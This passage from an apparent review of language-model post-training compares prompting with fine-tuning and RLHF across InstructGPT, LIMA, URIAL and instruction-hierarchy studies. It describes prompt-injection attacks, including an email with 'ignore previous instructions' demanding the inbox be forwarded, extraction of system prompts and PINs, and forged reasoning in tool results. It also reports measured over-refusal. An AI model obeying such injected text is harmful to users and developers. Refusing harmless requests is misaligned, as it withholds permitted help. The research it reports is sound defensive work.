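The choice of training requests mattered a great deal. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0. Both are collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Part of that gap could come from reinforcement learning, which the FLAN and T0 models did not have. But both also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the labellers' answers to 13,000 prompts. All three of those models learned by imitation, so the type of request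 seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. The researchers point out that public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those made up about 18% of customers' requests, while text generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. A single run can therefore serve many uses if its training requests resemble them.

InstructGPT also provides a little evidence about successor models. Ouyang and colleagues trained one 6-billion-parameter reward model and used it for policies of three sizes. Each policy needed its own reinforcement learning run, but none needed a new set of human rankings. However, the three base models all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so this is weak evidence about a successor with different pretraining.

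### The alignment tax

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it for one set of requests can make it worse at others. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The researchers call this kind of loss, which comes from training a model to behave as people want, an "alignment tax". They worried that a large loss would encourage people to use models without such training.

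They reduced the loss by mixing pretraining into reinforcement learning, so that each update also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, and the tests use different scales.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining mixed in |
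|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The repair worked well on three of the tests and hardly at all on DROP. Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the loss on DROP, since a model that had only imitated the labellers' answers already scored 15.8. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the repaired model scored 33.3 on DROP, close to GPT-3's 35.3, and matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2. Both tests score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so some of the loss may come from how the model phrased its answers without examples to follow.

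Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. In tests on the smallest model, even a hundred times the usual penalty did not restore the lost performance, and the reward fell considerably. Training that model for twice as long, with pretraining text mixed in, also pushed its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 slightly below GPT-3's. Further training on the same data can therefore reduce performance, which is a reason not to repeat a run without good cause.

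Training InstructGPT from a pretrained model took much less computing than the pretraining had. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. These numbers leave out the labellers' time, and post-training now takes a much larger share of computing for some models. But they help explain why OpenAI could run the procedure more than once on a base model that it could not have afforded to keep pretraining from scratch.

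### Behaviour that still depended on the prompt

In tests of toxic language, RLHF made a difference only when the prompt also asked the model to be polite. The researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and an automatic classifier scored the completions for toxicity. Without an instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.231 and InstructGPT 0.234. With an instruction to complete the sentence politely and respectfully, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and InstructGPT 0.196. Human ratings followed the same pattern.

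When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 for toxicity and GPT-3 scored 0.285. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, so its output was more or less toxic depending on the instruction. This fits the guidance for labellers during training, which put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If the guidance had ranked harmlessness first, the same method might have produced a model that was polite by default, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

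They did consider training the model to refuse some requests. But applications carry different levels of risk, so a single fixed rule would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Someone building a toxicity filter, for instance, may legitimately need toxic examples. They concluded that developers would probably want to adjust what a model refuses at the time of use.

### Requests that were rare in training

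Ouyang and colleagues say it matters whether the training carries over to new kinds of request because it is "prohibitively expensive to have humans supervise models on every task they perform". If a model learned to follow instructions in general, labellers could train it on common requests and it would follow rare ones too.

Their evidence for this is a handful of examples. Little of the training data was in languages other than English. A language-identification program classed about 96% of it as English, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or more. Questions about computer code were also very rare. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced more story requests, as base models tend to. When they asked what a variable in a short program was for, InstructGPT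 gave a relevant but not quite correct explanation, while GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options.

The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, without measuring how often it occurred. GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time, and InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. French and code were rare in the fine-tuning data but not absent, and the base model had been trained on plenty of other text in pretraining. The examples make it plausible that instruction-following carries over, but they can't show how reliably or to which languages. Later experiments measured this properly.

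InstructGPT failed on some questions in plain English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and listed theories, including one about helping the brain out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that few training prompts contained false premises and that the model generalised poorly to such prompts. It also hedged too much on easy questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected that it did so because they had told labellers to reward humility and the reward model had learned this preference.

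For both problems, Ouyang and colleagues proposed collecting more data by having labellers look for requests that make the model fail. They wrote that the comparison and reinforcement learning steps "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons of the current best model's answers each time. In practice, most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had only learned by imitation, and a smaller number were of answers from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. InstructGPT showed that one general training run could serve many customers, but we can't tell from it how soon another run would be needed, because they did not report how much a further round improved the model.

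## Experiments that compare prompting with training

Labellers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time even to GPT-3 given well-chosen examples in its prompt, but a longer search might have found a better prompt. Other teams have compared prompted base models with trained ones more thoroughly, and their results depend on the prompt, the model and the length of the conversation.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

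In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They put fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, before each request. In each conversation, a person talked with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote this prompt quickly, before the team had any tests to tune it on.

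With the prompt, the models chose the better answer more often on about 200 test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their text also became less toxic, although none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Larger models generally gained more. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest.

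The drawback was that every request had to include the whole prompt, which left only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens that the models could take in at once.

Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would free the space it takes up in the context window, but the effect is different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with counting. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context will almost certainly continue with 64. A model fine-tuned on the same list is unlikely to start a new text with 64, though it will continue the sequence if someone begins to count. Similarly, fine-tuning on the prompt's fourteen conversations makes similar conversations more likely, but the model doesn't then behave as if those conversations were in its context.

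The team therefore trained in the prompt's effect, a method they called context distillation:

1. They collected ordinary text, half of it from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.
2. They put the prompt in front of each text and ran the 52-billion-parameter model over it. At every token, they stored the model's fifty most likely choices with their probabilities.
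3. They removed the prompt and trained a model to give the same probabilities for the same text.

The loss is

KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X is the text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. It reaches zero when the new model, without the prompt, predicts the text exactly as the original does with it. Nobody had to compare any answers for this.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, including toxicity. In live conversations, contractors preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time. The team treats this as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

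Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting could improve models much more. A prompted model imitates the kind of assistant its pretraining text suggests, so it may wrongly imply, for example, that it can book a flight. People who compare answers can rate those that make this claim lower, but a prompt can prevent it only if its author anticipated the problem.

Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft later improved the method in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). The model in training writes its own answer without the prompt, and a second model, which does see the prompt, supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model actually makes. The team tested this on models that already had post-training, using a system prompt for medical questions. The table gives the percentage of 500 questions each model answered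 correctly.

| Model | No prompt | System prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

Training the prompt into the model worked better than supplying it each time, and the same was true of a second system prompt, for spotting hateful posts. But only the distilled models had been trained on questions from the same collections as the test questions, which may explain some of their lead. With 500 questions, a gap of three or four points could also be due to chance, though the distilled models did better in every comparison.

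### The claim that training mainly teaches a style

If fourteen conversations in a prompt can turn a base model into a passable assistant, post-training may not have much to add. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of this idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's word for the later training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce many kinds of text, and training picks out the kind in which a helpful assistant answers. A fairly small set of examples should therefore be enough.

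"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it what style and format to answer in. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200, and drew the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the answers kept to one style.

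On 300 test requests, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Against GPT-4, then the strongest model available, the figure was 43%. The models were built on different base models, so these results can't isolate the effect of RLHF. In a cleaner comparison, people also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from another dataset. The quality of the examples therefore mattered more than their number when training by imitation.

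Some behaviours did need their own training examples. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to just six of ten malicious requests. It handled conversations over several turns much better after the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to its training data.

### Three examples in place of training

LIMA still involved changing the weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) asked how far a base model could get without any weight changes. They first compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, to its base model.

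Researchers had a chat model answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the corresponding base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the chat model had chosen next. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly belonged to stylistic or safety-related phrases, such as "Thank you", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Words that carried facts, such as the name of a dog breed, were usually the base model's first choice. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

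These percentages probably understate the effect of training, because the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" is a kind of prompt. In an answer of 200 tokens, the two models' top-ranked tokens would differ at about 45 positions. A difference at one position can determine the rest of the answer, since an answer that begins "I cannot", for example, will probably end as a refusal.

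Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt for base models called URIAL. Its 1,011 tokens contain a system prompt and three sample questions with answers. The questions concern renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, then gives details, often in a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. The answer about the friend comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better to do.

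For the test, the researchers assembled 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful instructions on safety. The table shows the averages over all six qualities.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Trained version |
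|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (imitation only) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

GPT-4 scored 4.8, so the larger prompted models came surprisingly close to it. The trained models also had faults that the prompted ones avoided. For instance, Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Lin and colleagues thought training might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act in several steps.

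The prompt also drew on models trained with RLHF. Its sample answers imitated the style of ChatGPT and similar models, and its system prompt was adapted from Llama 2 Chat. The experiment shows that a base model can copy a style from three examples, but that style came from models that had already learned from human feedback that people liked it.

### The same prompt on more models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the URIAL prompt on nine base models, including the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI let them use. They used MT-Bench, a standard test in which the model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Five of the nine comparisons appear below.

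| Model | First question, prompted | First question, trained | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first question, the prompted model won only for Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested, and lost for the other seven. It lost for all nine on the follow-up question.

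The two studies disagree partly because of follow-up questions. URIAL's three examples each contain one question and one answer, and only 8% of Lin and colleagues' test came from MT-Bench. They showed that a prompted model could hold a longer conversation but did not measure how well. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The trained version scored 7.73, so the two-turn examples closed a little under half of the gap.

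The trained models used for comparison had also improved. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the trained version's first-question score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the prompted base model's rose only from 7.61 to 7.71. The first trained Mistral 7B was similarly easy to beat, unlike its successor. The scoring may have contributed too. Lin and colleagues graded qualities such as clarity and engagement, which a prompt about style is well suited to improve, and most of the better models scored above 4.3 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish them.

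Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with the full prompt. The trained version did well under almost any settings.

Zhao and colleagues also tried many more examples, since newer models can take much longer prompts. First-question scores improved up to between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Follow-up scores fell as single-turn examples were added, eventually below those of a base model with no examples. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them in bulk. Adding three more examples, chosen from 100 candidates, raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-question score from 6.95 to 7.81, not far from the trained version's 8.27. But the examples were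 chosen using MT-Bench, the same test that produced these scores, and the gains on another test were less consistent.

Their most informative experiment used the same examples as a prompt and as data for supervised fine-tuning. On first questions, the two methods performed about equally for Mistral 7B with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompted score. Fine-tuning did better on follow-up questions for both models, although neither method was given any two-turn examples. So a prompt is a reasonable choice with a few dozen good examples, at least for single questions, while training can make use of thousands. The experiment did not include RLHF.

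### Newer tests of what training adds

The models behind these scores date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer comparisons suggest that the answer depends on what is measured.

In mathematics, large base models can solve most of the problems that their trained versions can. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models eight worked examples and then problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A model got credit if any of 20 attempts was right. The base version of Kimi K2, a large model, solved 97.9%, and the trained version solved 95.8%. Small models gained more from training. On the harder Math-500 problems, training raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%. However, this scoring doesn't show how reliably a model gets the right answer, which matters because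 a user normally sees only one attempt.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have called it vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that LIMA and URIAL show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) respond by measuring that degree as the number of bits of added material a model needs to reach a given score. The material can be a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights.

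Very little added material can improve a base model's performance. The base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. With 4,358 bits of added material, about 545 bytes, Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2%. Prompts gave modest gains with the fewest bits. Fine-tuning on selected examples gave larger gains but took more bits, and stored changes to the weights took the most.

In these tests, post-training made short prompts much more effective and greatly reduced the number of bits needed to reach a model's best score. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little beyond 10,000. That version's post-training had included practice material for GSM8K, which probably explains part of the drop. Post-training also raised the best achievable scores. The best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a model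 with 3 billion parameters, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

Training seems to maintain a chatbot's personality under pressure better than a system prompt does. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small chatbots eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. A larger model answered requests with a description of the character in its system prompt, while the small model answered without it. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own, then fine-tuned it on its own written reflections on its character. The trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by a system prompt, with no loss on common tests of ability. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so a system prompt may work better in a larger one.

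### Training a model to obey its prompt

Most developers prompt a finished chatbot rather than a base model, and the chatbot's earlier training affects how much their prompt can achieve. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the skill of following an instruction from that of deciding which of two conflicting instructions takes priority.

Base models are poorly suited to resisting text in the prompt that they shouldn't follow. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested models on claims that contradict what they had learned, and found that base models were generally at least as easily swayed by the prompt as post-trained models, with some exceptions. A model that goes along with whatever it reads gives a developer little protection against a user who contradicts the system prompt or a web page with hidden instructions.

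*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that opens a message containing the words "ignore previous instructions" and a demand to forward the whole inbox. Chatbots often gave such text the same priority as the developer's instructions. The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then text from tools such as web search.

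"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to rank system messages above user messages, using two kinds of example. For instructions that agree, the examples split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to respond as if the system message had contained the whole request. For instructions that conflict, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. A car sales chatbot should therefore switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but shouldn't sell a car for a dollar. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on these examples improved the model's defence against attempts to extract its system message by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, improved by over 30%, although the training data included none.

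The same study compared training with prompting. Wallace and colleagues gave a model without the special training a system message that set out the ranking and told it to ignore any lower-level instruction that conflicted with a higher one. The trained model was far more robust. Adding the written ranking to the trained model sometimes helped further. But training also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

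OpenAI has since repeated this kind of training on a newer model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, using short programs instead of a reward model to check each answer. For example, a system message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and a program would check whether the PIN appeared in the answer. A second AI model wrote the conflicting messages and kept revising them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, so the attacks became harder as the model improved. Some tasks penalized needless refusals, such as refusing to reveal a password that was explicitly described as not secret.

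The training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. It cut the per-task success rate of paid attackers, who could keep refining their attempts, from 36.2% to 11.7%. It also made an ordinary prompt more effective. With a safety policy in the system message, the model gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time, down from 6.6% before the training. It remained about as helpful, even though the training used only simple tasks graded by programs, none of which covered safety. General chat quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropping from 71% to 66%.

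Guo and colleagues also tried adding defences to the prompt, such as repeating the developer's instruction after the user's message. These helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but they made the trained version only slightly more robust and reduced its general ability more.

Such training has to be extended as developers find new conflicts between instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) increases the number of levels in the hierarchy to five. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that current models do poorly when two whole tasks conflict, rather than a task and a restriction, and that existing training sets lack such cases. It addresses this with another round of preference training, on 9,544 new pairs of answers. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites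 an attack that placed forged reasoning in user messages and tool results and worked 60% of the time against leading models.

A model that can solve a problem stated in one message may fail when the same details arrive over several, because it sticks to its earlier wrong answers. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to correct this, with the model's answers to the complete question as a reference. Training used only mathematics, but the improvement extended to code and summarisation. Similar training may also help models keep following standing instructions over many later messages, though that is a somewhat different task from solving a problem revealed in stages.

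### Choosing between a prompt and a training run

When one model serves many applications, its maker trains it to follow system messages in general, and each developer writes a message for their own application. If the model follows these messages reliably enough, developers can do much of the adaptation through prompts.

A prompt adds computation to every request, but less than its length suggests. Lin and colleagues point out that a service can process a fixed prompt once, store the result and reuse it for later requests. Distilling the prompt into the weights removes this computation and frees the space the prompt takes up in the input. The training can be short. Ye and colleagues used 50 steps with 128 answers each, or 6,400 in total, on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers with long, stable prompts and heavy traffic have the most to gain from distillation.

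Prompts are easier to change than trained models and easier to move from one model to another. Zhao and colleagues used the same URIAL prompt on base models from three companies, whereas Maiya and colleagues had to train 33 models to put eleven characters into each of three chatbots. A developer who switches to a successor model can keep the old prompt but should test it again, because models given the same URIAL prompt scored from 5.75 to 8.28 on first questions.

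In these experiments, trained behaviour generally held up better than prompted behaviour under follow-up questions and against hostile users. But paid attackers still beat the trained GPT-5-Mini on more than one task in ten, so an application that handles private data or payments also needs safeguards outside the model.

These comparisons can't show how well the best possible prompt would do, because nobody can try every prompt. When URIAL loses to a trained model, a better prompt might have won, as Zhao and colleagues' search for examples suggests. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of RLHF when the trained model is a company's chatbot. Companies combine imitation, RLHF and other training, on data that is often secret, so the gap between a prompted base model and a finished chatbot measures the effect of post-training as a whole. To measure the effect of RLHF alone, researchers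 would need to train the same base model with and without the reinforcement learning step and test both versions on the same requests.

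## Tests on tasks, languages and domains absent from the training

A model needs new training for a new kind of use only if the behaviour it has already learned fails to appear there. Researchers check this by training a model in some settings and testing it in others. The model might have scored just as well in the new setting before the training, or after extra training of any sort, so the better experiments include a second model that starts from the same point and gets an equal amount of different training. If the first model does better in a setting that neither has trained on, something it learned has transferred.

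### Requests further from the training data

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models trained only with supervised fine-tuning to models that also went through RLHF afterwards. The RLHF models therefore had more training in total. The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, with GPT-4 as the judge.

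One pair of models was trained to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and then tested on news articles. The RLHF model was better on both kinds of text, but the two models' performance fell by about the same amount between Reddit and news, so RLHF improved the summaries without improving how well the skill transferred. The reward model was nearly as accurate on news, where people also agree less with one another. It picked the summary people preferred 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts.

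A second pair of models was trained to follow general instructions. On varied requests from public collections, both again lost about the same amount of performance, although GPT-4 favoured the RLHF model slightly more often than it had on familiar requests. The hardest test, which was also the furthest from the training data, used requests with several steps, many of which built on earlier ones. The RLHF model lost much less performance in this test, the only one where it generalised clearly better.

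RLHF also made the answers less varied. When the researchers generated 16 summaries of the same post with each model, the RLHF model's were much more alike in wording and meaning. Even its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although in theory it should bring back some of the starting model's variety. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone may be better for uses such as writing fiction, where people want several different options.

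Current models are far stronger, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers were still studying the loss of variety three years later, for example in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026).

### From English to other languages

InstructGPT's French story about a frog was a single hand-picked example. Later experiments measured transfer between languages and found that it depends on the behaviour as well as the language.

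Preference training in English can make a model less toxic in other languages too. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several base models with direct preference optimisation on 24,576 pairs of English texts, one toxic and one not. They then gave the models the beginnings of texts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The proportional fall was smaller for Llama 3, perhaps because it was trained with a method that used less compute and adjusted under 2% of its parameters.

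This seems to happen because the models handle toxicity in much the same way in every language. Li and colleagues found units in mGPT that responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and training in English made these units less active. The benefit was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It tended to be larger for languages in which the model was good at matching sentences with their English translations, so the transfer probably relies on what the model learned about both languages in pretraining.

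Training to refuse harmful requests transfers less well to other languages. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which English safety training had limited effects in other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of training text. *LSR* (2026), a test of model safety in West African languages, cites a study in which RLHF cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with a lot of training text but by only 20% in those with little.

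Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless English prompts and took the average difference between the two, which earlier research had linked to refusing. Then they measured how much of this difference reappeared in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% did in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs they report, and in about half the difference pointed slightly the opposite way. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

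Oppong and colleagues did not measure the models' answers in this test. A weak signal could mean, as they believe, that a model understood a harmful request but failed to connect it with refusing. A model that barely understood Twi might show the same pattern. Safety training in Twi might fix the first problem, while the second would call for more Twi in pretraining.

A developer who needs to train in a new language may be able to reuse human ratings from another language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, used a reward model trained on ratings in one language to improve a model's answers in another. They tested this on summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. For summaries, they tried both reinforcement learning and generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest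 score. For dialogue, they relied on the second method because reinforcement learning worked poorly on that dataset.

Speakers of the target language preferred the resulting responses to those from supervised fine-tuning alone, in the best cases more than 70% of the time. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's quirks more easily when both use the same language. For example, if a Spanish reward model scores certain Spanish words too highly, a Spanish chatbot can learn to overuse them, but a German chatbot would rarely write them.

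An alternative is to translate the rating data automatically and train a new reward model on it. Across all 30 pairs of different languages, this did slightly worse on average than reusing the original reward model, with a win rate of 57.5% against 58.8%. So the human judgements didn't have to be collected again for each language, although the optimisation had to be repeated. However, all six languages have a good deal of training text, and reusing the reward model assumes that a good answer in one language would also be good in another. That may be wrong where customs differ, for instance in advice about family matters.

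Other methods change the training so that safety carries over better. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of this research, describes one that doesn't require pairs of preferred and rejected answers in every language. It also reports that training a model to copy another model's refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points when the developers didn't first filter out ambiguous refusals.

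### A small share of training on good conduct

Earlier studies found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated settings. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way.

The OpenAI researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and planning for what might go wrong. A language model then wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one of twelve fields, from law to creative writing. In one, a user drafting a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a study the chatbot cited earlier is real. In another, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP tour in 50 minutes, which would mean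 updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. For example, the chatbot should plainly retract the claim about Crohn's disease, and any plan for the robots should include conditions for stopping the update.

These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the ordinary data. On new conversations of the same type, covering seven of the traits, the trait-trained model averaged 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406.

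The more informative tests were 53 evaluations built independently of this dataset, covering deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and other subjects. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Scores on science questions and programming also rose, so the better conduct didn't come with a loss of ability.

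The training data covered twelve fields, so some of the evaluations could still have resembled it. The team therefore trained another model, using only health conversations for the 5%, and tested it on other subjects. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations and scored an average of 11.3 points higher across all 19. On programming tasks that have no honest solution, its score for not cheating was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the comparison model. In a reverse test, the team left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which used criteria written by physicians.

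Another training run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It showed no significant improvement over the comparison model on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven of them. The gains therefore depended on which answers the training rewarded, not just on practice with difficult conversations.

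Some of the improvement might have come from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, and the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday chats the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When the team counted only the requests that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, but the difference nearly disappeared on two important ones. The scores were 0.551 and 0.549 on a test of scheming, and 0.610 and 0.613 on a test of deception in the models' written reasoning. More frequent refusals may account for most of the gain on those two, although refusing can be the right response to some of the requests.

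The researchers also tried to override the models' good behaviour by adding a persona to the prompt. The table gives average scores over five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Persona in the prompt | Ordinary training only | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives forbidden mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

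The harmful personas did much less damage to the trait-trained model than to the other model. The careful persona helped both about equally, so a developer could still use a prompt to steer the trait-trained model in useful directions.

Finally, the team fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 drop for another model. On general questions about alignment, its score fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that this time the other model hadn't gone through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

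This training hardly counts as human feedback. A language model wrote the conversations, and the paper describes neither human comparisons nor who or what applied the criteria during training. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach conduct that carries over to subjects well outside the training data, but whether ordinary human comparisons would have the same effect remains open.

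### From chat to agents that use tools

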